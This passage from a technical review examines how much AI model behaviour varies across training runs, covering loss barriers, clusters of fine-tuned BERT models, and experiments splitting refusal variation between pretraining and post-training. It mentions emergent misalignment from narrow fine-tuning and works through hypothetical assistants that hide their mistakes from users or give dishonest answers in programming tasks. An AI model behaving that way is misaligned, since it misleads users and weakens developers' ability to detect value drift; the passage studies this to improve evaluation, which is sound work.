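$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

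At $\alpha = 1$ this is model A, at $\alpha = 0$ it is model B, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every weight is the average of the two. The mixtures require no training, so a researcher can simply compute the loss $L$ of each one. The barrier height is the most by which the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of A and B:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

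If A has a loss of 0.50, B has 0.54 and the halfway model has 0.90, the barrier is at least 0.38. When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape and training as a walk downhill, so two linearly connected models lie in the same basin and a barrier is a ridge between two basins. This picture is imperfect because, with millions or billions of weights, there are usually winding paths around a ridge that the straight line crosses.

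### When a run's basin is settled

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find how early in training a run's basin is settled. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies with different data orders and random alterations of the images. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

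| Network | Images | Copies ended up connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies split at the very start, every network except LeNet had a barrier so high that the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. The results hardly changed when Frankle and colleagues gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, so having less time to drift apart probably doesn't explain why copies that split later are connected.

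The percentages in the table refer to error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer to reach the connected stage, and Inception-v3 didn't reach it within the range tested.

If language models behave similarly, a developer who saved money by restarting from a checkpoint partway through training would underestimate the noise floor, because all the reruns would stay in the original run's basin.

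### Barriers from swapped units

Two models can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, where the first passes on the input $x_1$, the second passes on $x_2$, and the output is the first minus the second. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match, so it gives the same output for every input. But the output weights are $(1,-1)$ in one network and $(-1,1)$ in the other. They average to $(0,0)$, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input.

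*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such reorderings for ResNet-50 at about $10^{55109}$. Two runs that start from different random weights are unlikely to arrange their units in the same order, so we should expect a barrier between them even if they learned the same thing.

Ainsworth and colleagues developed ways to undo the reordering by rearranging one network's units to match the other's. One method runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most similarly. A faster method pairs units by their weights alone. After rearrangement, two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 had no loss barrier between them.

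That result supports a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most ordinary training runs would lie in one basin if their units were suitably reordered. But the evidence is incomplete. Reordering lowered the barrier on ImageNet without removing it, and it didn't lower the barrier in Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing experiments match networks one pair at a time, whereas a single shared basin would require one ordering of each network that fits all the others at once. With three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider, which is some evidence that this is possible. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so if ordinary runs do share a basin, the training method is partly responsible, not just the architecture.

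Swapped units are much less of a problem for runs that fine-tune the same base model, because the units start in the same order and fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle them. A barrier between two such runs is therefore better evidence of a real difference.

### Two groups of BERT models

Earlier work on image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were linearly connected. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds for text, using McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. They first took the five models that did best on the sentences with rearranged words and the five that did worst. The best models were linearly connected to one another, and so were the worst. But the loss on familiar sentences rose on the line between a good model and a bad one.

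To group all 100 models, they used a stricter measure than barrier height. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1}\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma)$$

Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.50. The barrier height is zero because the loss never rises above 0.50. But the loss does rise by 0.06 between the two low points, and the convexity gap detects this.

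A standard clustering program then split the models into two groups by their convexity gaps, using only the loss on familiar sentences, not the rearranged ones.

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on familiar sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Mean accuracy on rearranged sentences | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

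Models in the smaller group mostly ignored sentence structure and relied on which words the two sentences shared. Models in the larger group used syntax, but they tended to treat any clause inside the first sentence as true, so they might infer from "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" that the judge slept. The smaller group tended to make this mistake less often. Juneja and colleagues suspect that its models had failed to learn syntax rather than found a better strategy.

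The means and standard deviations in the table imply that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on rearranged sentences. The rest is variation within the groups. So these BERT models fall into distinct groups, and they also vary widely within the larger group.

The smaller group was also measurably worse on the familiar test. Its accuracy was half a point lower, which is 2.5 standard deviations, but few developers would worry about a gap that small. The comparison is slightly circular because the program formed the groups from the loss on the same sentences.

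Juneja and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method to check whether swapped units could have caused the barriers. The method returned the existing order of the units as the best one, so the basins are probably separate, unless it missed a better order. They also found winding paths between the groups on which the loss on familiar sentences stayed almost constant. Models along those paths did badly on rearranged sentences, so a constant loss on familiar data doesn't guarantee constant behaviour elsewhere.

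Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned runs often improves image classifiers, but it has worked less well for text classifiers. Juneja and colleagues suggest that some of the text-classifier averages may fall on a barrier between basins. When all the runs share a basin, a developer might also be able to shrink the run effect in a model by averaging their weights before release.

### Runs that stay in their group

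Juneja and colleagues tested whether runs in the smaller group had merely fallen behind and would join the larger one with longer training. They fine-tuned another 100 BERT models to recognize when two questions mean the same thing, and these also formed two groups. During training, some models near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one, but models deep inside either group moved closer to its centre. A developer therefore can't count on further training to merge the groups, but might be able to tell early on which group a run will end up in.

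Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023) examined where in the network McCoy and colleagues' models differ. They joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on familiar sentences. Accuracy hardly fell when the join was in the early layers. When the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if one model was good at rearranged sentences and the other was bad, but barely changed if both were good or both were bad. So the models seem to process sentences similarly at first and differ in how their last layers use the result.

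That difference was visible without any unusual test sentences, which would help a developer who doesn't know what to test for. But Brown and colleagues had picked the ten best and ten worst models by their scores on the unusual sentences, and did not try to find the groups without those scores.

### Two peaks across seeds

With enough runs, groups can show up in the scores themselves. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 200 seeds for each model size to train small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one low and one high.

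They found the same pattern in a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Pretraining it 80 times would have cost too much, so they replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they didn't learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. Above 20%, every run learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run even at 10%.

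In a third experiment, however, more capacity made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between runs. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, a task that allowed either a structural rule or a word-order rule, as in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules, which means that they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs learned the structural rule and scored 100%, while some scored 0%.

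Two peaks can be an artefact of the scoring. If a 40-digit answer counts as right only when every digit is right, a small difference in skill can look like the difference between success and failure. So Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' losses, which have no such threshold, and the clusters remained. For the multiple-choice and question-formation tasks, they confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest single-peaked distribution.

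Yet the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 Qwen runs had a single smooth peak, so training loss alone would not have revealed the two kinds of model.

As Zhao and colleagues increased the model size or the share of relevant data, the proportion of successful runs usually changed gradually, while the most common result could jump from failure to success. A successor's recipe might likewise change only how often each of the two kinds of model appears. However, the clusters here concern skills such as addition and answering in the right format, and replacing whole layers with random weights is a harsher disturbance than using a new seed in normal post-training.

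### Where the groups are weak or missing

Several results suggest that distinct groups are far from universal. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained longer with a slightly different objective. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models formed no clear groups and did better on rearranged sentences. With BERT, the groups nearly disappeared when the researchers trained the new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The groups may therefore depend on a rough start to fine-tuning that a developer can avoid.

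Models in different weight-space groups can also behave similarly. On a stress test for the duplicate-question task, the two groups averaged 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models were in one group, and the remaining model did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, only the two CLIP versions that generalized best showed a split between good and bad seeds, out of all the combinations of architecture, pretraining and training images. This is partly to be expected, since runs can't split this way if they all fail on unfamiliar images.

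In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a study closer to values, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for a different minimum of the loss and did not find one. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the step size) rose and fell during training. They hoped some schedules would lead to a minimum where the model had learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. To look for one, they compared runs in pairs and recorded the largest case where one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

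On a set of 24 questions, that largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 to 320 questions. Most of the apparent advantage came from using too few questions. The alignment scores mostly followed the training loss, so runs that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly behaved worse in general.

This is evidence against a second, better-behaved group that is easy to reach, but it doesn't rule one out. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule instead of the seed, used one model and one dataset for this search, and trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. They also note that the runs might share one minimum or sit in different minima that all produce misalignment. Rare groups are also easy to miss. If a group contains 12% of runs, as the smaller BERT group did, there is a 28%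 chance that none of ten runs with different seeds will fall into it.

### The debate over path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger's essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* breaks the general question into parts researchers could test separately. Do the differences between runs form a spectrum or a few clusters? Does a run stay in a cluster once it has entered? Can someone who inspects the model halfway through training predict how it will turn out? The essay suggests, without proof, that the answers tend to be correlated. If clusters are stable, a small change during training should have no lasting effect, while a large enough one should move the run permanently into another cluster.

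Such stability would let a developer learn more about the finished model from a check halfway through training, and it would make an early correction more likely to last. The disadvantage is that two companies, or one company on two occasions, could follow nearly the same procedure and get models that behave differently.

Kirk (2023) argued in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that fine-tuning the largest language models of the time was probably path-dependent. Kirk reasoned from the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa. When pretraining has nearly converged, so that more of it would change little, one set of features is probably the most useful for the new task, and every fine-tuning run will use it. When pretraining stops earlier, several sets may be equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on chance. Developers of large language models usually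 made only one pass through their data and stopped far from convergence, so Kirk expected those models to resemble BERT.

Some evidence supports this account. Kirk cites an experiment in which fine-tuning from later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa was more likely to produce connected models. Kirk also notes that the developers of an early summarization system trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best, which suggests that the seed mattered.

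However, the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is less clear than Kirk's argument requires. Kirk reads Juneja and colleagues as showing that RoBERTa runs are linearly connected. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among those runs, but the barriers between them were about as large as BERT's. Kirk presents the argument as speculation that experiments could test, and expects fine-tuning to be more consistent for models such as LLaMA, which had more pretraining data for their size.

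In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay, people disagreed partly because they meant different things by "path dependence". The commenter who expected almost no path dependence was thinking of random seeds. Another commenter described a small network trained with an extra penalty on large weights for about 100 steps. The penalty's effect on the network's decisions persisted for at least 5,000 steps after it was removed. This commenter argued that nearly every seed could lead to the same outcome while a simple, deliberate change to training leads to another.

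Both can be right, and the distinction matters when comparing a predecessor with its successor. Only variation across seeds belongs in the noise floor. A small change to the recipe that sends every run into another group causes value drift, and the drift could be large even if the developer considered the change trivial. So a low noise floor does not imply that small changes to a recipe are harmless.

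One commenter proposed that the loss depends little on the path training takes, while particular behaviours depend on it moderately to strongly. The BERT and Qwen results fit this proposal well. Another commenter expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from feedback loops like the one in reinforcement learning. None of the basin experiments described here included such a loop.

### What two groups do to a noise floor

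Suppose that 80% of a recipe's runs produce a model that hides its mistakes from users in 5% of cases, and 20% produce one that does so in 60% of cases. Ignore measurement noise for now. The average rate is 16%, and the standard deviation between runs is

$$\sigma_b = \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}\;\times 55 = 22 \text{ points}$$

The bell-curve formula then gives a noise floor of $2.77 \times 22$, or about 61 points. This is more than the 55 points by which two runs of this recipe can differ at most, so if the predecessor hides 5% of its mistakes and the successor hides 60%, the increase still counts as ordinary variation.

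That verdict is correct in one sense. Repeating the predecessor's recipe would have had a 20% chance of producing the same jump, so the jump alone is weak evidence of value drift. But users now have a model that hides most of its mistakes. The floor is also useless for detecting real drift here. Even if a new recipe put every run in the worse group, raising the average by 44 points, no comparison of one predecessor with one successor could exceed the floor.

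All of this assumes that the developer knows the standard deviation, but suppose they have to estimate it from three reruns. All three land in the larger group 51% of the time, and the estimated floor is then close to zero. If the successor comes from the smaller group, the developer will conclude that the new recipe caused the 55-point jump, even if the recipe had no effect. When the three reruns include both kinds of model, their standard deviation is 32 points and the estimated floor is 88. Three reruns of this recipe therefore give a floor of about 0 or about 88, and neither is near the 61 that the true standard deviation gives.

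Rarer groups are harder to find:

| Share of runs in the smaller group | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 12% | 68% | 24 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

If a developer has enough runs to see two groups, it is better to replace the single noise floor with the share of runs in each group, the typical rate in each, and a separate floor for the variation within each. On 1,000 unrelated prompts with one answer each, measurement noise alone would give a floor of about 2 points in the larger group and 4 in the smaller. A successor at 12% would then stand out because it belongs to neither known group, whereas a single floor of 61 points would have hidden it.

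A successor at 60% clearly belongs to the worse group, but to learn whether the new recipe makes that group more common, the developer has to compare the share of each recipe's runs that fall into it. If the share rose from 20% to 50%, the developer would need about 39 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard test at the 5% level. That many complete pretraining runs of a large model would be unaffordable. But the BERT models split into groups during fine-tuning alone, and if an assistant's runs do the same, the developer has to repeat only the post-training.

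## Whether differences come from pretraining or from post-training

Repeating only post-training takes much less compute than repeating all of training, but it reveals only the differences that arise in post-training. If most of the variation between runs comes from pretraining, the resulting noise floor will be too low for evaluating a successor with a new base model. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers need several pretraining runs on the same data and several post-training runs on each resulting base model.

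### The 150-model refusal experiment

Chang and colleagues ran such an experiment on refusals. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 datasets that differ in source, filtering and mixing. For each dataset, it contains three 1-billion-parameter base models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in the seed, which set both the initial weights and the data order.

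The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, producing 150 models. The post-training began with supervised fine-tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

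Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and a grading model identified the refusals. Chang and colleagues then correlated the refusal rates on each request for every pair of models, using Spearman's correction to remove the effect of sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
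| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changed which requests a model refused, while a new pretraining run changed this noticeably. Also switching to different data made little further difference. These three comparisons ranked in the same order on all 25 datasets, and the gap between the first two stayed between 0.145 and 0.209.

The gap also appeared in smaller models. On one dataset it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Chang and colleagues then replaced the refusal examples in post-training with examples from other public sources. For the same base models and seeds, the gap was 0.175 with the original examples and 0.178 with the new ones, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of safety data.

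A correlation of 0.811 still means that two runs mostly agree. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the requests that one model refused least often and measured how often other models answered them. A model with the same base answered 99.4% as often, a model from another run on the same data 93.1% as often, and a model with different data 91.9% as often. A second run therefore shares most of the first run's weaknesses.

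Some of this agreement arises because certain requests are easy or hard for every model to refuse. For 1,212 of the requests, the researchers could estimate how much of each refusal rate came from features shared by many requests. When they subtracted that part, the gap on those requests rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remainder is a model's reaction to the specific request, and models with the same base share much more of it than models with different bases.

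These reactions are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and compared refusal rates to find the model from the same run that had been post-trained with the other seed. They found the right one every time, and when they used just 50 randomly chosen requests, they were right 98% of the time. When they used the same method to identify the dataset of an unfamiliar run, they were right for only 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have been right for about two.

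### Which requests and how many

The correlation between two models' refusal rates across requests doesn't show whether one model refuses more often overall. Suppose model A refuses four requests 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time, and model B refuses them 80%, 60%, 20% and 0% of the time. The correlation between A and B is 1, although B refuses ten percentage points less often. Model C, with rates of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, refuses as often as A on average, but the correlation between A and C is −1.

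Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the overall refusal rate separately. They attributed 49% of the variance between models to the pretraining data, 32% to differences between base models trained on the same dataset, and 19% to the post-training seed. The pretraining data affected how often a model refused much more than it affected which requests the model refused.

The correlations allow a similar split for the pattern of refusals. If the sources of variation add up and all models vary by similar amounts, a correlation is the share of the variance that two models have in common. Of the variance in a model's pattern, 77.9% would then be common to all the models, the data would add 3.2%, the pretraining run 17.3% and the post-training seed 1.6%. Leaving out the common part makes the two splits comparable:

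| Source of the difference between models | Pattern of refusals | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | about 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | about 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | about 7% | 19% |

The estimates in the second column are much more certain than those in the third. The 95% intervals for the overall rate are 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed, so it is unclear whether the base model contributes more than the post-training seed to the overall rate.

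Together, the two kinds of chance variation are large enough to mislead a developer who trains only one model. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points, while the datasets' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With more than 64,000 answers per model, sampling noise could account for at most about 0.2 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per dataset. Using three base models per dataset, with one post-training run each, would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

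The grading model missed many refusals, which weakens the study. By its labels, the models answered 52.8% of the harmful requests, but the researchers checked a sample of labels and estimated the true figure at 27.8%. Shared grading errors could also make models with the same base look more similar than they are. When the researchers labeled answers from four models themselves, the uncorrected gap was 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 by the grader's labels. The gap is very probably real, but its size is less certain.

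The models are also all small by current standards, come from one family, and were post-trained with one method. That method had no reinforcement learning stage, where chance differences can compound. In a commercial assistant with a long reinforcement learning stage, post-training could well contribute more of the variation than it did here.

### Reruns from an identical seed

Reusing a seed doesn't recreate a base model exactly, but the copy might still refuse much the same requests. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more, from the same initial weights and with the same data in the same order. The two reruns could differ from each other only through rounding, known as hardware nondeterminism. They could also differ from the original because it was trained with different hardware and software. Chang and colleagues then applied the same post-training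 to all three base models, using four seeds.

If the seed determined the refusal pattern, models from these three runs would have correlated at about 0.985, as models with the same base do on this dataset. Their average correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

Hardware nondeterminism alone was enough to produce most of the difference. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, but correlated at only 0.851 with each other. They correlated at 0.839 and 0.842 with the original run, which used different hardware and software, so that change had no clear additional effect.

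Chang and colleagues also trained two runs, one sharing only the initial weights with the original and the other sharing only the data order. Each gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 when neither was shared. This fits Jordan's result for image classifiers, where a tiny change early in training caused almost as much disagreement as entirely new seeds.

The small advantage of an identical seed, 0.030, may not hold in general. Its interval of 0.021 to 0.040 accounts only for variation from the choice of requests, and the researchers repeated only one seed. Still, a developer who loses a base model's weights can't recover its refusal pattern from the seed unless the original training also forced a fixed order of operations. Giving the successor the predecessor's seed won't lower the noise floor much either.

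### Gender bias and reward models

Two older studies also found that the pretraining run affects behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. Sellam and colleagues tested their 25 copies of BERT on sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person with a certain occupation. They trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to decide whom the pronoun referred to, then computed the same kind of bias score as D'Amour and colleagues, a correlation with real employment figures.

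Accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2 points across pretraining seeds. The bias score averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the same seeds. Some of this range came from training the classifiers, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part of it to pretraining.

Their design favours that result, however, because they kept BERT's weights frozen while training the classifiers, so the later stage could do little to change what the base model had learned. Post-training an assistant changes the whole model. The study shows that pretraining alone can produce large chance differences in a measured bias, but it is weak evidence about how much of the difference would survive post-training of that kind.

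Eisenstein and colleagues fully fine-tuned their reward models, and the pretraining run still affected how the models scored answers. When one reward model chose the best of several answers, other models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run scored that answer higher than models from different runs did. Models that shared a pretraining run apparently tended to make the same mistakes.

This affected how well combining reward models worked. The researchers averaged the scores of five models, or combined them in similar ways, to reduce the influence of individual errors. Five models from different pretraining runs gave better results than five that shared the same pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, though both groups did better than a single model. Repeating only the fine-tuning left some shared errors in place. The researchers built these models in 2023 on T5, an older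 type of language model.

### A contrary result from BERT classifiers

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuning caused more disagreement than pretraining. The researchers pretrained BERT models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds. Their main task was the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used.

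For BERT-Base, two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds differed on 8.5% of test examples. Using different pretraining seeds as well raised this to 10.6%, so a new pretraining run added only about two points. Accuracy across all 50 models had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Zhong and colleagues also split the variance of correctness on each example. For BERT-Base, fine-tuning contributed 0.043 and pretraining 0.010. This matches the disagreement figures, since the expected disagreement between two models is twice the variance that they don't share:

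$$2 \times 0.043 = 8.6\% \qquad\qquad 2 \times (0.043 + 0.010) = 10.6\%$$

Across all tasks, fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining. The ratio was larger in bigger models. On the main task, it rose from about 2 in the smallest model to about 6 in the largest, partly because pretraining variance fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Zhong and colleagues and Chang and colleagues disagree. One is that Zhong and colleagues tested their classifiers on the kind of examples the classifiers had been trained on, where fine-tuning pushes every base model towards the same answers. The classifiers' remaining disagreements are probably on borderline examples, where small changes can flip the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also agreed well on data similar to their training data, and differences between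 pretraining runs appeared mainly on new answers.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning seeds can also cause very large differences on unfamiliar examples. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models all came from one pretrained BERT, yet their accuracy on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

A more likely reason is that the fine-tuning seed affects different things in BERT and in Chang and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adds a new layer, and the seed determines its random initial weights. Chang and colleagues' models already produced text, so post-training needed no new layer and the seed only changed the order of the examples. Juneja and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the groups among BERT models nearly disappeared when the new classifier was trained alone for a while before the rest of the network was updated.

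The two studies also measure disagreement differently. A slight shift in probability can flip a classifier's label, which counts as a complete reversal, but the same shift would change a refusal rate over 20 answers only slightly. If an assistant always gave its most probable answer, its post-training seeds might appear to matter more than they did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

Post-training an assistant is closer to Chang and colleagues' procedure than to training a new classifier, so their result is probably the better guide for refusals. The reward model used in reinforcement learning is an exception, because developers usually make one by adding a new output layer. If they retrain the reward model, the assistant's post-training could therefore show some of the variation that Zhong and colleagues found.

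### Differences that appear only in later training

Two base models can look equivalent after supervised fine-tuning and then react differently to the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. They pretrained each branch on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. They then gave all the branches the same post-training, with three seeds.

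Of the two most informative branches, one finished pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety text containing descriptions of harmful scenarios, drafts of unsafe responses and criticism of those drafts. After supervised fine-tuning, their scores for refusal, instruction following and general ability were within about one point of each other. DPO on preference data about helpfulness then made both branches refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal score fell by 32.2 points for the web branch and 24.0 for the safety branch.

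The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a greatest-common-divisor task. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

The order of the texts mattered as well as their content. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 21 points under DPO in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 36 points in the branch trained on it first.

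Lu and colleagues changed the data on purpose, so these are recipe effects. Nobody has shown that chance differences between pretraining runs can stay hidden in the same way, though it seems plausible. If they can, a developer couldn't establish that two base models are interchangeable by fine-tuning both briefly and comparing the results. Comparing the networks' internal activations may not establish it either. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared several measures of how similar two networks' activations are. Some could predict differences in performance on unfamiliar data, but in one set of models none did better than chance.

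The effect also shrank when the final text was a smaller share of pretraining. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety branch's advantage after DPO fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the text equaled 0.1% of earlier training, and to about 0.5 when it equaled 0.0125%. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests.

The experiment also shows that a training stage can change behaviour a lot without adding much to the noise floor. DPO lowered refusal by more than 20 points in both branches, but the standard deviation of the drop across seeds was only 0.8 points in one branch and 0.1 in the other. A developer who adds such a stage should expect a large recipe effect and a small run effect. Three seeds are too few to measure the run effect well, but it is clearly much smaller than the average drop.

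### Shared base models and the noise floor

The run effect $b$ can be split into a part that comes from the base model and a part that arises in post-training. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ be their standard deviations. If the successor has a newly pretrained base model, both parts differ between predecessor and successor, and the noise floor is

$$F_{\text{new}} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{post}}^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

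If the successor has the predecessor's base model, the first part affects both models and at least partly cancels:

$$F_{\text{shared}} \approx 2.8\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{post}}^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the base model's effect on the predecessor and its effect on the successor. At $\rho = 1$ a chance feature of the base model raises or lowers both scores equally and cancels out of the difference, while at $\rho = 0$ sharing the base model does not reduce the noise in the difference.

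The benefit can be estimated from Chang and colleagues' split of the variance in the overall refusal rate. The base model accounts for 32% of the variance and the post-training seed for 19%. With negligible measurement noise, the shared floor would be $\sqrt{19/51}$, or 61%, of the floor for a new base model. If $\rho$ were 0.5, it would be 83%. Both figures are rough because the intervals around the shares are very wide. The benefit should be greater for the pattern of refusals, which depends much more on the pretraining run.

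Sellam and colleagues used this cancellation to try to reduce gender bias. They continued pretraining all 25 BERT copies on text with swapped pronouns. The treated copies had bias scores from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps considerably with the original range of 0.1 to 0.7. But comparing each treated copy with the untreated copy from the same run showed an average drop of 0.162 (p = 0.001). The researchers also pretrained 25 new copies on the swapped text from scratch. Their scores were another 0.064 lower than those of the treated copies, but this difference was not statistically significant, partly because the new copies had no counterparts to be paired with and partly because the difference was smaller.

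The size of $\rho$ for a real successor is unknown. Chang and colleagues' models with a common base also had the same post-training recipe, but developers normally change the recipe before releasing a successor. Lu and colleagues' branches show how the cancellation can fail. Their base models had nearly equal refusal rates after supervised fine-tuning but reacted differently to DPO. If a predecessor had received only supervised fine-tuning and its successor had also received DPO, the base model's effect would have been close to zero in the predecessor and several points in the successor, so almost none of it would have cancelled.

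If a successor has a new base model, repeating only the post-training would give a noise floor about 61% as high as the correct one, by Chang and colleagues' figures. Ordinary differences between pretraining runs would then look like value drift.

If a predecessor and its successor have separate base models, a correlation of about 0.8 between their refusals is almost no evidence about whether the new data changed the model's values, because two runs on the same data would give the same result. If the two models share a base, that correlation would be far below the 0.984 that Chang and colleagues found for unchanged post-training, and the changes to post-training would be the likely cause of the difference.

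A lower noise floor makes changes easier to detect, but it doesn't improve the shared base model. Suppose pretraining happened to produce a base model that leads to dishonest answers in long programming tasks. Every assistant built on it may inherit the problem, and each successor will look much like its predecessor. The developer would need a direct test of honesty to notice the problem, and a second pretraining run to find out that it was due to chance.

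## Harmfulness, bias and emergent misalignment across fine-tuning seeds

Every run in Chang and colleagues' post-training learned from the same examples of refusing harmful requests, so changing the seed made little difference. But many changes in a successor model are side effects of training aimed at something else, and runs can differ more in behaviour that training doesn't directly target. Several groups have repeated this kind of fine-tuning with different seeds.

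### Harmful answers after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small released assistants, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, that contained no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils, as judged by a grading model.

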